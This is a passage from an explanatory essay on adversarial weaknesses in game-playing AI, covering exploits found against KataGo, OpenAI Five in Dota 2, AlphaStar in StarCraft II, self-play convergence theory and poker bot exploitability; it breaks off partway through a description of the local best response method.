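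There appears to be no published test of cyclic attacks on these transformers. The site's strength ratings can't replace one, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which has trained specifically to set up rings. The 2024 experiment shows that a transformer can learn the same weakness, but it isn't a reliable guide to KataGo's transformers, because the one it tested was much weaker and, unlike them, had no special training on rings.

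Wu describes the problem as unsolved in an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, which seems to predate the switch to transformers. The retrained program judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but Wu expects it to fail on some ring that is large enough and combines the right features. Training can't include every combination, because two groups racing to capture each other can differ in how many liberties they have, how many they share and how large their enclosed spaces are, and sometimes three or four groups are involved.

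Wu also gives an example of a rule of thumb that fails when a group forms a ring. Go players call the enclosed empty points that make a group safe its *eyes*. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten part of the surrounding group and force its owner to fill the eye in. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four diagonal points around it. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, the group loops round and connects through both eyes, so two eyes that look false are enough to keep it alive. People also misjudge this shape at first. According to Wu, they usually understand it soon after someone explains it, while a neural network needs many varied examples.

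## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots against the public

People found the weaknesses in OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2 on their own, whereas the people who beat KataGo had copied their method from a trained attacker. OpenAI twice invited the public to try to beat a bot that had just defeated top professionals, first in 2017 and then on a much larger scale in 2019.

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map, with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, called a *hero*. A team wins by destroying the *Ancient*, a structure in the other team's base. Three paths called *lanes*, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called *creeps*, march down the lanes from both sides and attack any enemies they meet. Players earn gold, mainly by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that make their hero stronger.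 A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game usually lasts about 45 minutes.

### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI started with a one-against-one version of Dota 2, which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned by self-play, without imitating human games or searching ahead. In August 2017 it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on stage at The International, the game's main annual tournament. Earlier that week it had won 10–0 against Arteezy and 6–0 against SumaiL, who was then considered the best one-against-one player.

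One professional, Pajkatt, won a game against an early version of the bot. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that he bought a magic wand, a healing item, much earlier than usual, then lured the bot into a fight and healed himself partway through. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand because none of the few dozen sets of items used in its training included one. OpenAI added Pajkatt's items to those sets and continued training.

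OpenAI then set up the bot at an event at The International, where visitors played more than 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means they could. The methods that worked were of three kinds:

- *Creep pulling.* The player runs up to the bot's creeps just as they appear, so that they give chase, and repeats this with each new group. Eventually dozens of creeps are following the player around the map. Without them, the bot's tower slowly falls to the player's own creeps.
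- *An early speed advantage.* The player buys two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, and is then much faster than the bot at the start of the game. This allows a quick first kill, and the player has to use the head start to get another.
- *A level-one kill.* The player kills the bot before either hero has grown stronger, by landing three to five hits in quick succession with an area attack called a raze.

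Of the three exploits, OpenAI described only the level-one kill as needing a lot of skill. The players who managed it had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, when 99.99% of all players were below 7,500. They won by aiming better than the bot could dodge, which is close to ordinary good play. Creep pulling is the clearest non-strategic exploit, because it hardly involves fighting the bot and works only if the bot doesn't stop it. The speed advantage is in between, since anyone can buy the items but the player still has to win two fights. Some odd tricks failed. The Dota personality SirActionSlacks lost after trying to distract the bot by rushing at it with couriers, the units that deliver items.

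OpenAI thought it could fix all three weaknesses the same way as Pajkatt's, by adding the situations to training. But it did not expect this to be enough for the full game, where so many unusual situations can arise that a bot has to handle some that were not in its training.

### From two losses to a win over the champions

For the full game, OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which controls each of a team's five heroes with a copy of the same neural network. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it through self-play using PPO, the algorithm later used to train the humanoid attackers. Five played against its current version in 80% of training games and against earlier versions in the other 20%. The earlier versions were included to prevent *strategy collapse*, in which an agent learns to beat its latest version and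 forgets how to play against anything else.

The choice of earlier version depended on how much trouble it still caused. Each saved version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the training program picked it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current version won, the program lowered the old version's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of saved versions. Versions that Five could already beat therefore came up less and less often. The researchers also varied the heroes, their starting strength and their items at random, so that Five would meet a wider range of situations. But every opponent was still some version of Five.

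In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of very strong players, most of them former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reports that the audience then chose heroes that would put Five at a disadvantage in the third game, and the humans won. Later that month, Five lost both of its games at The International, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese star players. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

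The lengths of these games fit a pattern. Berner and colleagues list five losses by OpenAI Five to strong human teams, all in August 2018, and the shortest took almost 36 minutes. Its wins that month took between 17 and 25 minutes. Earlier in training, Five concentrated on large group fights and neglected to build up resources for later. If it gained an early advantage, it won quickly, but if the other team avoided fighting, Five fell behind and could not recover. Later versions learned to avoid fights and collect resources when they were behind.

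In April 2019, after ten months of training, Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) puts Five's total experience at about 45,000 years of play. Five had also won private matches against three other professional teams. The win over OG did not show whether Five still had its old weakness. In a Reddit thread about the match, gwern, who writes about AI, pointed out that OG had never put Five far enough behind to test this.

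### Three days against anyone

OpenAI then let the public play against Five from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out how exploitable it was. Before the event, Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, predicted in a blog post that somebody would find a simple trick that Five couldn't handle. He also quoted N0tail, one of OG's players, who thought his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games against Five.

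Five did not learn from the Arena games. In a Reddit question-and-answer session opened by nadipity of OpenAI's Dota team, the developers explained that they had exported a fixed copy of the network a few days earlier. Every team therefore faced the same opponent and could repeat whatever had worked. Players used Reddit and Discord to share the weaknesses they found.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. Five won 7,215 of them and lost 42, so the human win rate was

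$$\frac{42}{7257} \approx 0.58\%.$$

However, 3,140 of Five's wins were games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after the choice of heroes. Without these games, the rate is

$$\frac{42}{7257 - 3140} = \frac{42}{4117} \approx 1.02\%.$$

The higher figure probably overstates the public's chances, because people mostly abandoned games they were losing. The lower figure counts every abandoned game as a loss for the public, including a few that ended for technical or personal reasons. The true rate is probably between the two, and Five won about 99% of its games by either count.

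The wins were very unevenly spread. Only 29 teams ever beat Five, and one of them won ten games. According to ONE Esports, it won them in a row. If every team had had the same 0.58% chance in every game, the probability of winning ten particular games in a row would have been

$$\left(\frac{42}{7257}\right)^{10} \approx 4 \times 10^{-23}.$$

If such a run could have started at any game in the Arena, its probability rises only to about 3 in $10^{19}$. Whether the wins were consecutive also makes little difference, because a team with a 0.58% chance per game would win ten games out of 30 only about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

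The average is therefore almost useless for predicting this team's results. Teams differ in skill, but even a team that won half its games against Five would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning ten in a row. It would need to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance of doing so. The team had evidently found a way of playing that beat Five nearly every time.

Few other teams won more than once. The remaining 32 wins belonged to 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won only once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three games in a row, but that would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 teams. Engadget may have counted teams differently.

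### How one team kept winning

According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins relied on *split-pushing*. Players who split-push spread out, attack buildings in lanes where the enemy is absent, and leave when the enemy arrives. Normally, a team gathers its heroes to fight for a well-defended building. A team that moves as a group of five can defend only one lane at a time, so it has to either divide up or keep losing buildings elsewhere.

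The team combined this with several other tactics:

1. It killed Five's creeps before they could reach its base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, a rule known as backdoor protection, so Five's heroes couldn't break through even when they arrived together.
2. It used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and get away.
3. It bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once Five's Ancient was exposed, the players could destroy it quickly, because Five was slow to realise that it had to defend it.

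These tactics avoided group fights, where Five was strongest. Its heroes coordinated their attacks extremely well, and it reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical person.

Five's training probably encouraged the problem. At one stage, Berner and colleagues noticed that its heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The researchers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalising them for leaving, although this made little difference in a later experiment. If Five's opponents in self-play also tended to group together, it would have had little practice against a team that stayed apart.

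One developer said in the Reddit session that self-play had also led Five to greatly underestimate how well a five-hero attack would work against humans, because it had only ever tried one against opponents who defended as well as it did. Another participant suggested that training, which changes the network in small steps, might be unable to get from group attacks to split-pushing. A developer replied that strategies that look very different to people are not necessarily far apart in the network's parameters. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

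Some of the weaknesses came from the software around the network. Fixed scripts chose Five's items, decided the order in which its heroes learned abilities, and controlled its courier. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called these scripts a clear weakness that more training wouldn't change, but thought Five could still learn to deal with invisibility. The scripts may have contributed to its trouble with invisibility too, since players need to buy special items to reveal invisible heroes. Five also received incomplete information about the game. For instance, it could not observe where some area attacks had landed, so its heroes walked into them and left only after taking damage.

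### Whether split-pushing was an exploit

Split-pushing, or attacking elsewhere while the opponent is grouped together, is a normal strategy that human teams use against each other. Before the Arena opened, a commenter in gwern's thread had described it as the usual answer to Five's style of early group attacks. If split-pushing were all that had happened, Five would simply have lost to a better strategy.

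But the method also depended on blunders that a competent human team would be unlikely to repeat. Experienced players go back to defend their Ancient because they lose if it falls. When an opponent starts using invisible heroes, they also buy items to reveal those heroes. Five made the same mistakes from game to game because it could not learn from its losses.

The three-way test used for the Go attackers would help here, but nobody appears to have run it. It requires an ordinary team that loses to Five but beats the team with ten wins. OG is an obvious candidate, since it had lost to Five 2–0 a few days earlier. If results in Dota 2 followed a single ranking of strength, the team that beat Five ten times in a row should have been much stronger than the world champions, which is hard to believe. However, OG played only two games in that match, while the Arena team could practise against an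 unchanging opponent and read about other people's discoveries. N0tail estimated that OG would also have won reliably with enough practice. The difference in results may therefore reflect knowledge of Five more than skill, which still suggests an exploit, but one that takes good players to carry out.

The winners were good players. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first team to beat Five, in a game of about 45 minutes. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that this win came after 459 games, and that the 115 players who beat Five had an average rating of 6,500, well above the 5,000 that OpenAI had put at about the 95th percentile.

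Brockman concluded from the Arena that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-programmed bots. The evidence supports this if "easy" means that an average player could use them. Nothing in the Arena was as simple as creep pulling had been in 2017, and more than 99% of teams never won a game. He also said the result made OpenAI more confident that future AI systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert". This second claim is harder to accept because one team had apparently won ten games in a row. Someone trying to defeat a deployed system doesn't need a method that everyone can use, and can hire skilled people or train a program to do it.

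### What the Arena could not find

The overall win rate mainly measures how people did in their first few attempts. Teams played an average of 2.3 games each, far fewer than the 50 that N0tail had in mind. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had beaten Five after the first 1,000 games. If each of them had won once, the human win rate was 0.3% in those games and about 0.6% in the rest. The win rate would rise like this if players were learning from each other, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance.

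The public also had very little experience playing against Five. Even if all 7,257 games had lasted 45 minutes, they would add up to about 227 days, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Five's own 45,000 years. People need far fewer games than a learning algorithm because they already understand Dota and can reason about what might work. Still, the fact that players found a repeatable method with so little practice suggests that it wasn't especially hard to find. In a longer event, players might have found other methods, or more teams might have had time to master this one.

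The restricted rules make the result harder to apply to the full game. Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let a player control several units at once. The commenter in gwern's thread said that the fast-moving heroes best suited to split-pushing were not among the 17. People might have beaten Five more often with these heroes, but a version of Five that had trained with them might have tried split-pushing itself and learned to defend against it. Another commenter argued that professional teams had little reason to study a reduced version of the game that offered no prize money.

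Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against the humanoid robots, but nobody appears to have published a similar attempt against Five. Five was still much easier to beat than its record against people suggests, as another OpenAI agent showed. Soon after the Arena, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with their final software. Rerun used the same network design and about 20% of Five's training computation, and it won more than 98% of its games against the final version of Five.

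Rerun learned by ordinary self-play and presumably won by being a better player, so it isn't an adversarial policy. But its result shows that Five's training-compute robustness is at most about 20% of the computation used to train Five. An attacker that practised against Five directly might have needed much less.

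## AlphaStar: a human exploit and attackers built into training

Three months before OpenAI opened its Dota 2 bots to the public, a professional player beat AlphaStar, an agent that Google's AI company DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, with a trick that people had long used against computer opponents. DeepMind later trained a new version against agents whose only purpose was to find its weaknesses, so AlphaStar also offers some evidence on whether including attackers in training can prevent such exploits.

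In a standard StarCraft II match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to make buildings and military units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act at the same time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the other is doing. Each player chooses one of three *races*, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. No strategy beats all the others, so the game itself is non-transitive.

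### Ten wins and one loss

The first version of AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the agent first learned by imitating human games. Copies of it then played each other for 14 days in a *league*, and each gained up to 200 years of playing experience. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally plays Zerg, 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, also 5–0.

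Neither player could find a weakness in one game and use it in the next, because they faced a different agent each time. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) counts 11 agents for the 11 games AlphaStar played against the two men.

AlphaStar also had advantages that had little to do with strategy. It could observe every visible part of the map at once, while human players have to move a camera. In the recorded games, Korzekwa found 14 five-second stretches of combat in which AlphaStar averaged over 400 actions per minute without a misplaced click. No player clearly matched this in 15 recorded games between human professionals. An agent that wins its battles through fast and exact control can make poor decisions elsewhere without losing, so AlphaStar's ten wins are weak evidence that its other decisions were good.

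DeepMind announced these results in a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa played a new version that had to move a camera as people do, and this time he won. A commenter on *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* (2019), a blog post by the games columnist Shamus, describes how:

1. AlphaStar sent a large army towards MaNa's base.
2. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and began to do some damage, though not enough to threaten the base.
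3. AlphaStar turned its whole army round to deal with them.
4. When the army arrived, MaNa flew his units out of reach. The army set off again, MaNa's units came back, and the army turned round again.

Small raids like this are a normal tactic called harassment. A good human player would usually send a few units to deal with the raiders and carry on with the main attack. AlphaStar's repeated retreats gave MaNa time to build an army strong against the units AlphaStar tended to build, and he won the decisive battle.

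According to the commenter, players had used this trick against computer opponents for decades. Another commenter suggested that AlphaStar couldn't handle it because none of the copies it trained against had used it. Shamus added that if raids seldom worked between agents, training would have eliminated the agents that used them, and the defence would then have disappeared too. Both were guessing from outside DeepMind, but their explanation resembles KataGo's case, where large rings rarely appeared in self-play.

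### The camera and the shorter training

Unlike the earlier agents, the one that lost also had to control a camera and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the camera, the short training, and a flaw that all the agents shared but MaNa only discovered in his sixth game. He thinks the first two mattered most. The new agent seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, which would make it harder to split its army between attack and defence. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the new one, and they lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

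DeepMind's figures make short training a less convincing explanation. The new agent trained against an already strong league, and its internal rating rose above 7,000, about the same as those of the agents that beat MaNa in December. But this rating came from games against other agents, so it couldn't reveal a weakness to raids that those agents didn't use. MaNa could have told the explanations apart by trying the same raids against one of the December agents. Without that test, his win is good evidence that one agent had an exploitable weakness, but not that the earlier ones shared it.

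### Agents trained to find weaknesses

The next version could play all three races. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They trained 12 agents for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies as opponents, which produced a league of almost 900 players. The agents had three roles:

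- *Main agents*, one for each race, learn to beat everyone. These are the agents that DeepMind later tested against people.
- *Main exploiters*, also one for each race, learn to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter beats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the training program adds a frozen copy to the league and resets the exploiter to the network that imitates human players.
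- *League exploiters*, two for each race, look for strategies that beat every player in the league. The program saves copies of them in a similar way, but resets them only a quarter of the time.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post with the same short title, compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise. Such a friend tries to expose the player's flaws, not to play well against everyone.

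The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents. In another 50%, they faced saved players from the whole league, and in the remaining 15% mostly older main agents they could no longer beat and earlier main exploiters. To choose a saved opponent $B$ for agent $A$, the training program used a probability proportional to

$$f(x) = (1 - x)^p,$$

where $x$ is the share of games that $A$ wins against $B$, and $p$ controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose that $p = 2$ and there are three opponents, which the agent beats in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. It would then play about 1% of its games against the first, 23% against the second and 76% against the third.

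With this weighting, a rare but effective exploit still influences training. If an agent trained equally against 900 opponents, losing every game to one of them would lower its overall win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so training would do little to teach it a defence. OpenAI Five also played its most difficult past opponents more often, but they were all earlier versions of itself.

A main exploiter is close to an adversarial policy, but its victim keeps training, and the exploiter starts as a fairly good player. It begins from a network trained to imitate people, which already ranked above 84% of human players. Unlike KataGo's attackers, AlphaStar's agents also received a penalty during training for departing from human-like play. The penalty helped them find workable strategies in a very complex game, but it probably made them less likely to discover anything as strange as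 a robot winning by lying down.

### What the exploiters added

To measure the effect of the exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues trained three smaller leagues on one map, with Protoss only. They used two measures. The first was the Elo rating of the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. The second, *relative population performance*, compares whole leagues. Imagine a game in which each side picks one agent from its own league to play for it, without knowing the other side's choice. If $P$ is the table of win rates between the agents of two leagues, the measure is

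$$\text{RPP} = p_A^{\top} P\, p_B,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities with which each side should pick its agents if both choose as well as possible. A league scores well if it has answers to the other league's agents and no weakness common to all its own.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
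| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters improved both results, but neither result measures how exploitable the final main agent is. The Elo rating averages performance over known opponents. The population measure rates a league higher if its exploiters can beat the other league's agents, but people who play AlphaStar face a single main agent. A direct test would freeze the main agent from each league and train new attackers against each one with the same amount of computation.

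Another of the team's experiments shows that a rating can reveal little about an agent's weaknesses. Agents trained only by self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of agents that also practised against saved opponents. But the self-play agents won only 46% of games against their own toughest past version, compared with 71% for the other agents.

The full league provides better evidence that the main agents became harder to exploit. Over the 44 days, the main exploiters did worse and worse, although each new one started from the same network trained on human games and had the same maximum training time. This suggests that an attacker with limited training time became less likely to succeed. But as in KataGo's nine rounds of retraining, the failure of some attackers doesn't rule out a better one.

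The main agents also got better against 17 test agents from outside the league. Each followed a human strategy the researchers chose by hand, such as an early attack with flying units. These tests cover strategies people already knew about, unlike the attacks on KataGo and the humanoid robots, which those systems' developers hadn't thought of.

The exploiters were often specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted the non-transitive cycles in the league in which each agent beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters made up nine of the 12 agents in training, which is probably far too few to explain a ratio of 15,000 to one. Many exploiters must therefore have beaten players that were stronger overall, as adversarial policies do.

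This protection took three quarters of the training computation, because nine of the 12 agents were exploiters and all 12 trained on the same amount of hardware. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to copy the method for Zerg against Zerg games with a small fraction of AlphaStar's computing power. The agents kept improving, but after five days the league's strategies still varied little. Exploiters may therefore help much less when a team can't train on AlphaStar's scale.

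### Ninety games against anonymous opponents

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official StarCraft II server, where a rating system matches players of similar strength. Players could agree to take part in the experiment, but they didn't know which opponent was AlphaStar. The final version played 30 games with each race:

| AlphaStar's race | Wins | Rating |
|---|---|---|
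| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

These ratings placed it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. For comparison, TLO's rating was about 6,336. The result is good evidence of AlphaStar's general strength under fairer conditions than in January. Vinyals and colleagues say the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be if people could play it repeatedly.

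Finding an exploit usually takes several attempts against the same opponent. On the ladder, players didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, couldn't ask for another game, and usually met someone else next. A player who already knew a winning trick would have had no particular reason to use it. If one opponent in a hundred had happened to use a trick that always worked, AlphaStar would have met about one such player in its 90 games, and that loss would have looked like its other 28. OpenAI's Dota 2 Arena was a better test in this respect, because teams knew what they were playing and could return as often as they liked.

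DeepMind also changed the test when people began to recognise AlphaStar. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* (2019), players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings of those games showed actions that would be very difficult for a person. DeepMind stopped that stage of the test, which used an earlier version of AlphaStar, and regularly switched accounts for the final version. Switching accounts made sense for measuring strength, since people play differently when they know they are facing a program, but it also prevented players from working together to find a weakness.

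The test also left out unfamiliar maps. Blizzard, the game's developer, changed the ladder's selection of maps a few weeks beforehand. Vinyals and colleagues did not retrain AlphaStar, and it played only on the four maps kept from the old selection. David Churchill, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Smithsonian magazine (*A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, 2019) that AlphaStar needs training on each new map, while people adapt much more quickly.

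### How people beat the ladder versions

AlphaStar's final version lost 29 of its 90 games. The losses alone don't show that anyone exploited it, because Battle.net matches players with opponents who should have a reasonable chance of winning. DeepMind has published recordings of all of AlphaStar's ladder games.

Most descriptions of specific mistakes come from players who believed they had played against AlphaStar. Korzekwa reviewed some of their recordings before DeepMind published its own. The Dutch streamer Lowko beat an opponent that behaved oddly throughout the game and, near the end, flew workers into his base to attack his units. It also never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts nearly all good players use to select units. Opponents in other recordings didn't use them either, which makes it plausible that they were AlphaStar, though some may have been earlier versions.

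In these recordings, the suspected AlphaStar accounts sometimes trapped their own units inside their base with badly placed buildings, or kept to a plan that was clearly failing. They also crowded their units into a dangerous narrow passage to reach a single unit that the opponent had placed there. This last mistake looks the most exploitable, because an opponent can provoke it deliberately. It also resembles the error in MaNa's live game, where a small target drew a whole army out of position. But nobody in these sources reports using the bait repeatedly against an opponent known to be AlphaStar, so the sources don't show how reliably it worked.

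In a statement DeepMind published with the October results, MaNa praised the new version but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses, which he didn't name. Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. These are expert opinions rather than test results, though MaNa had already found one weakness in an earlier version.

### Better exploiters

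Later research suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed weaknesses that better ones could find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) gives each exploiter a specific goal to pursue, rather than letting it search freely for any way to win. These exploiters were much better than AlphaStar-style ones at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league as a whole. The method also teaches agents to model their opponent during a game and respond more to what it is doing, which might help them notice that the same two raiders keep coming back.

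The attacks on StarCraft II agents by Guo and colleagues, and the later attacks using bystanders, targeted agents other than AlphaStar, so their high success rates can't be applied to it. The closest equivalent to the KataGo experiments would be to freeze AlphaStar's final main agent and train an attacker against it for much longer than the league trained its exploiters, without penalising the attacker for playing unlike a human.

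## Why self-play leaves such weaknesses, with evidence from poker and other games

KataGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar all learned mainly by playing against copies of themselves or agents trained alongside them. In theory, this should remove weaknesses. Because one player wins when the other loses, each copy benefits from the other's mistakes, and training should correct any that lose games. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find the easy exploits and make the agent immune to them.

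### The convergence argument

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, so nobody can exploit it.

Some idealised forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium. One of the oldest is *fictitious play*. In each round, the player works out a best response to the average of all its earlier policies, then adds that response to the average. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the exploitability of this average shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

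Rock-paper-scissors shows how. Suppose the player starts with rock and, when two signs are equally good, picks the one it didn't just play:

| Round | New policy | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 |

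After 100 rounds the exploitability is 1/100, and the average is close to a third of each sign.

The simplest kind of self-play trains only against the latest version of the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and then rock comes back. Each new policy beats the last one, so progress looks steady, but the exploitability never falls below 1. Algorithms like PPO can learn to mix the three moves, but according to Rudolph and colleagues, the policies generally cycle, diverge or change chaotically instead of settling at the equilibrium. Adding older versions as opponents, as OpenAI did with Five, brings training closer to fictitious play.

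### Where trained networks depart from the theory

In Go, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, nothing is hidden and the players take turns, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise. The cycles in Go exist only because the players are imperfect.

The convergence proof assumes an exact best response in every round, but a trained network only approximates one. Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that learning can get stuck at a policy that no small change would improve, or that the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Self-play can then settle in a *local* equilibrium, where neither copy can improve through small changes, although a very different opponent would beat both. Retraining against one attacker may just move the victim to another local equilibrium that is safe from that attacker but not from the next. This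 would fit the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go.

The opponents in self-play also share the learner's errors. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, its copy does too, so neither is likely to attack it. Without such attacks, the mistake loses no games and training does not correct it.

An exact best response would account for every legal position, while an agent in self-play sees only the positions its own moves lead to. KataGo's 50 million games, at a few hundred moves each, covered roughly $10^{10}$ positions out of about $10^{170}$. Timbers and colleagues note that an opponent can lead an agent into unfamiliar positions with legal moves, either on purpose or by playing badly.

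In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searches for such positions directly. The method starts games of simulated football from many situations and estimates how much better a reference player would have done than the agent under test. It keeps the worst cases for each of 160 areas of the pitch. The method doesn't need an attacker to steer the game into those situations, so it may also find mistakes that no opponent could cause.

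Czempin and Gleave created a weakness by adding inputs irrelevant to the game. In *Simple Push*, a defender tries to stay close to a target while an aggressor tries to keep it away, and only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target. The usual attack failed against self-play agents. The researchers then let each player send one of 50 meaningless signals to the other at each step. A perfect player would ignore the signals, but an attacker in the defender's role now scored almost twice as much as the self-play defender had. The attack worked with 50 or more signals and failed with fewer than 25. This suggests that more inputs make an agent easier to attack. The evidence is stronger than that from the comparison of two-legged and four-legged sumo robots, because the rest of the game stayed the same.

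### Whether strong play becomes more transitive

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, gave a reason to expect cycles to cause less trouble at high levels of play. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play, where skill matters more than style.

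As part of their case, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous cycles exist. Their proof uses a set of numbered Go strategies. In the opening, each player signals its number through where it places its stones. Both then look up the winner in a prearranged table, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle. Go leaves room to signal at least 1,000 binary digits, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. But nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof only shows that huge cycles exist among mediocre strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish the overall shape.

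The evidence for the shape comes from experiments with nine games. Most of these used about 1,000 agents per game, generated from standard search algorithms with different search depths and random seeds, and included some agents that tried to lose. Non-transitivity peaked at middling skill, as predicted. However, the Go experiment used a three-by-three board, and some non-transitivity remained even among its strongest agents. A thousand agents is also a tiny sample, since even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the same shape in over 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, between ordinary players.

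The attack on KataGo doesn't fit the spinning-top model well. In the model's simplest version, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. KataGo is stronger than any professional, yet it loses to an attacker that loses to a novice. A cycle like this can't cross layers, so all three players would have to be in the same layer, and knowing a player's layer would then tell us very little about its skill.

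The hypothesis could still hold if KataGo is far from perfect play and therefore in the wide part of the top, but it would then offer no reassurance about any existing Go program. A better explanation is that the evidence for the hypothesis came from opponents that had not trained against one frozen victim. Search programs with random seeds and people on a games server were therefore unlikely to stumble on a strategy that beats only that victim.

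Czarnecki and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warn that a learning algorithm given the goal of beating certain opponents may find very weak strategies that succeed, and cite the exploits the public found against OpenAI Five as an example. The spinning top may therefore describe ordinary competition quite well, but the Go results are evidence against the further inference that a very strong agent is unlikely to lose to a weak one.

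### Poker bots that would lose less by folding

Poker researchers had been measuring exploitability for years before anyone attacked KataGo. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the bet sizes are fixed, they can compute it exactly. The no-limit game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, devised a cheap attacker, the *local best response*. It plays as follows:

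1. It starts with every two-card hand that the bot could hold, all equally likely.
2. After each action by the bot, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the bot would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This requires access to the bot's policy.
3. It estimates the value of each available action, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. If $w$ is its chance of winning, $P$ the pot and $c$ the cost of calling, a call is worth $wP - (1-w)c$. For a bet, it also counts the chance that the bot will fold.
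4. It chooses the most valuable action, or folds if none has a positive value.

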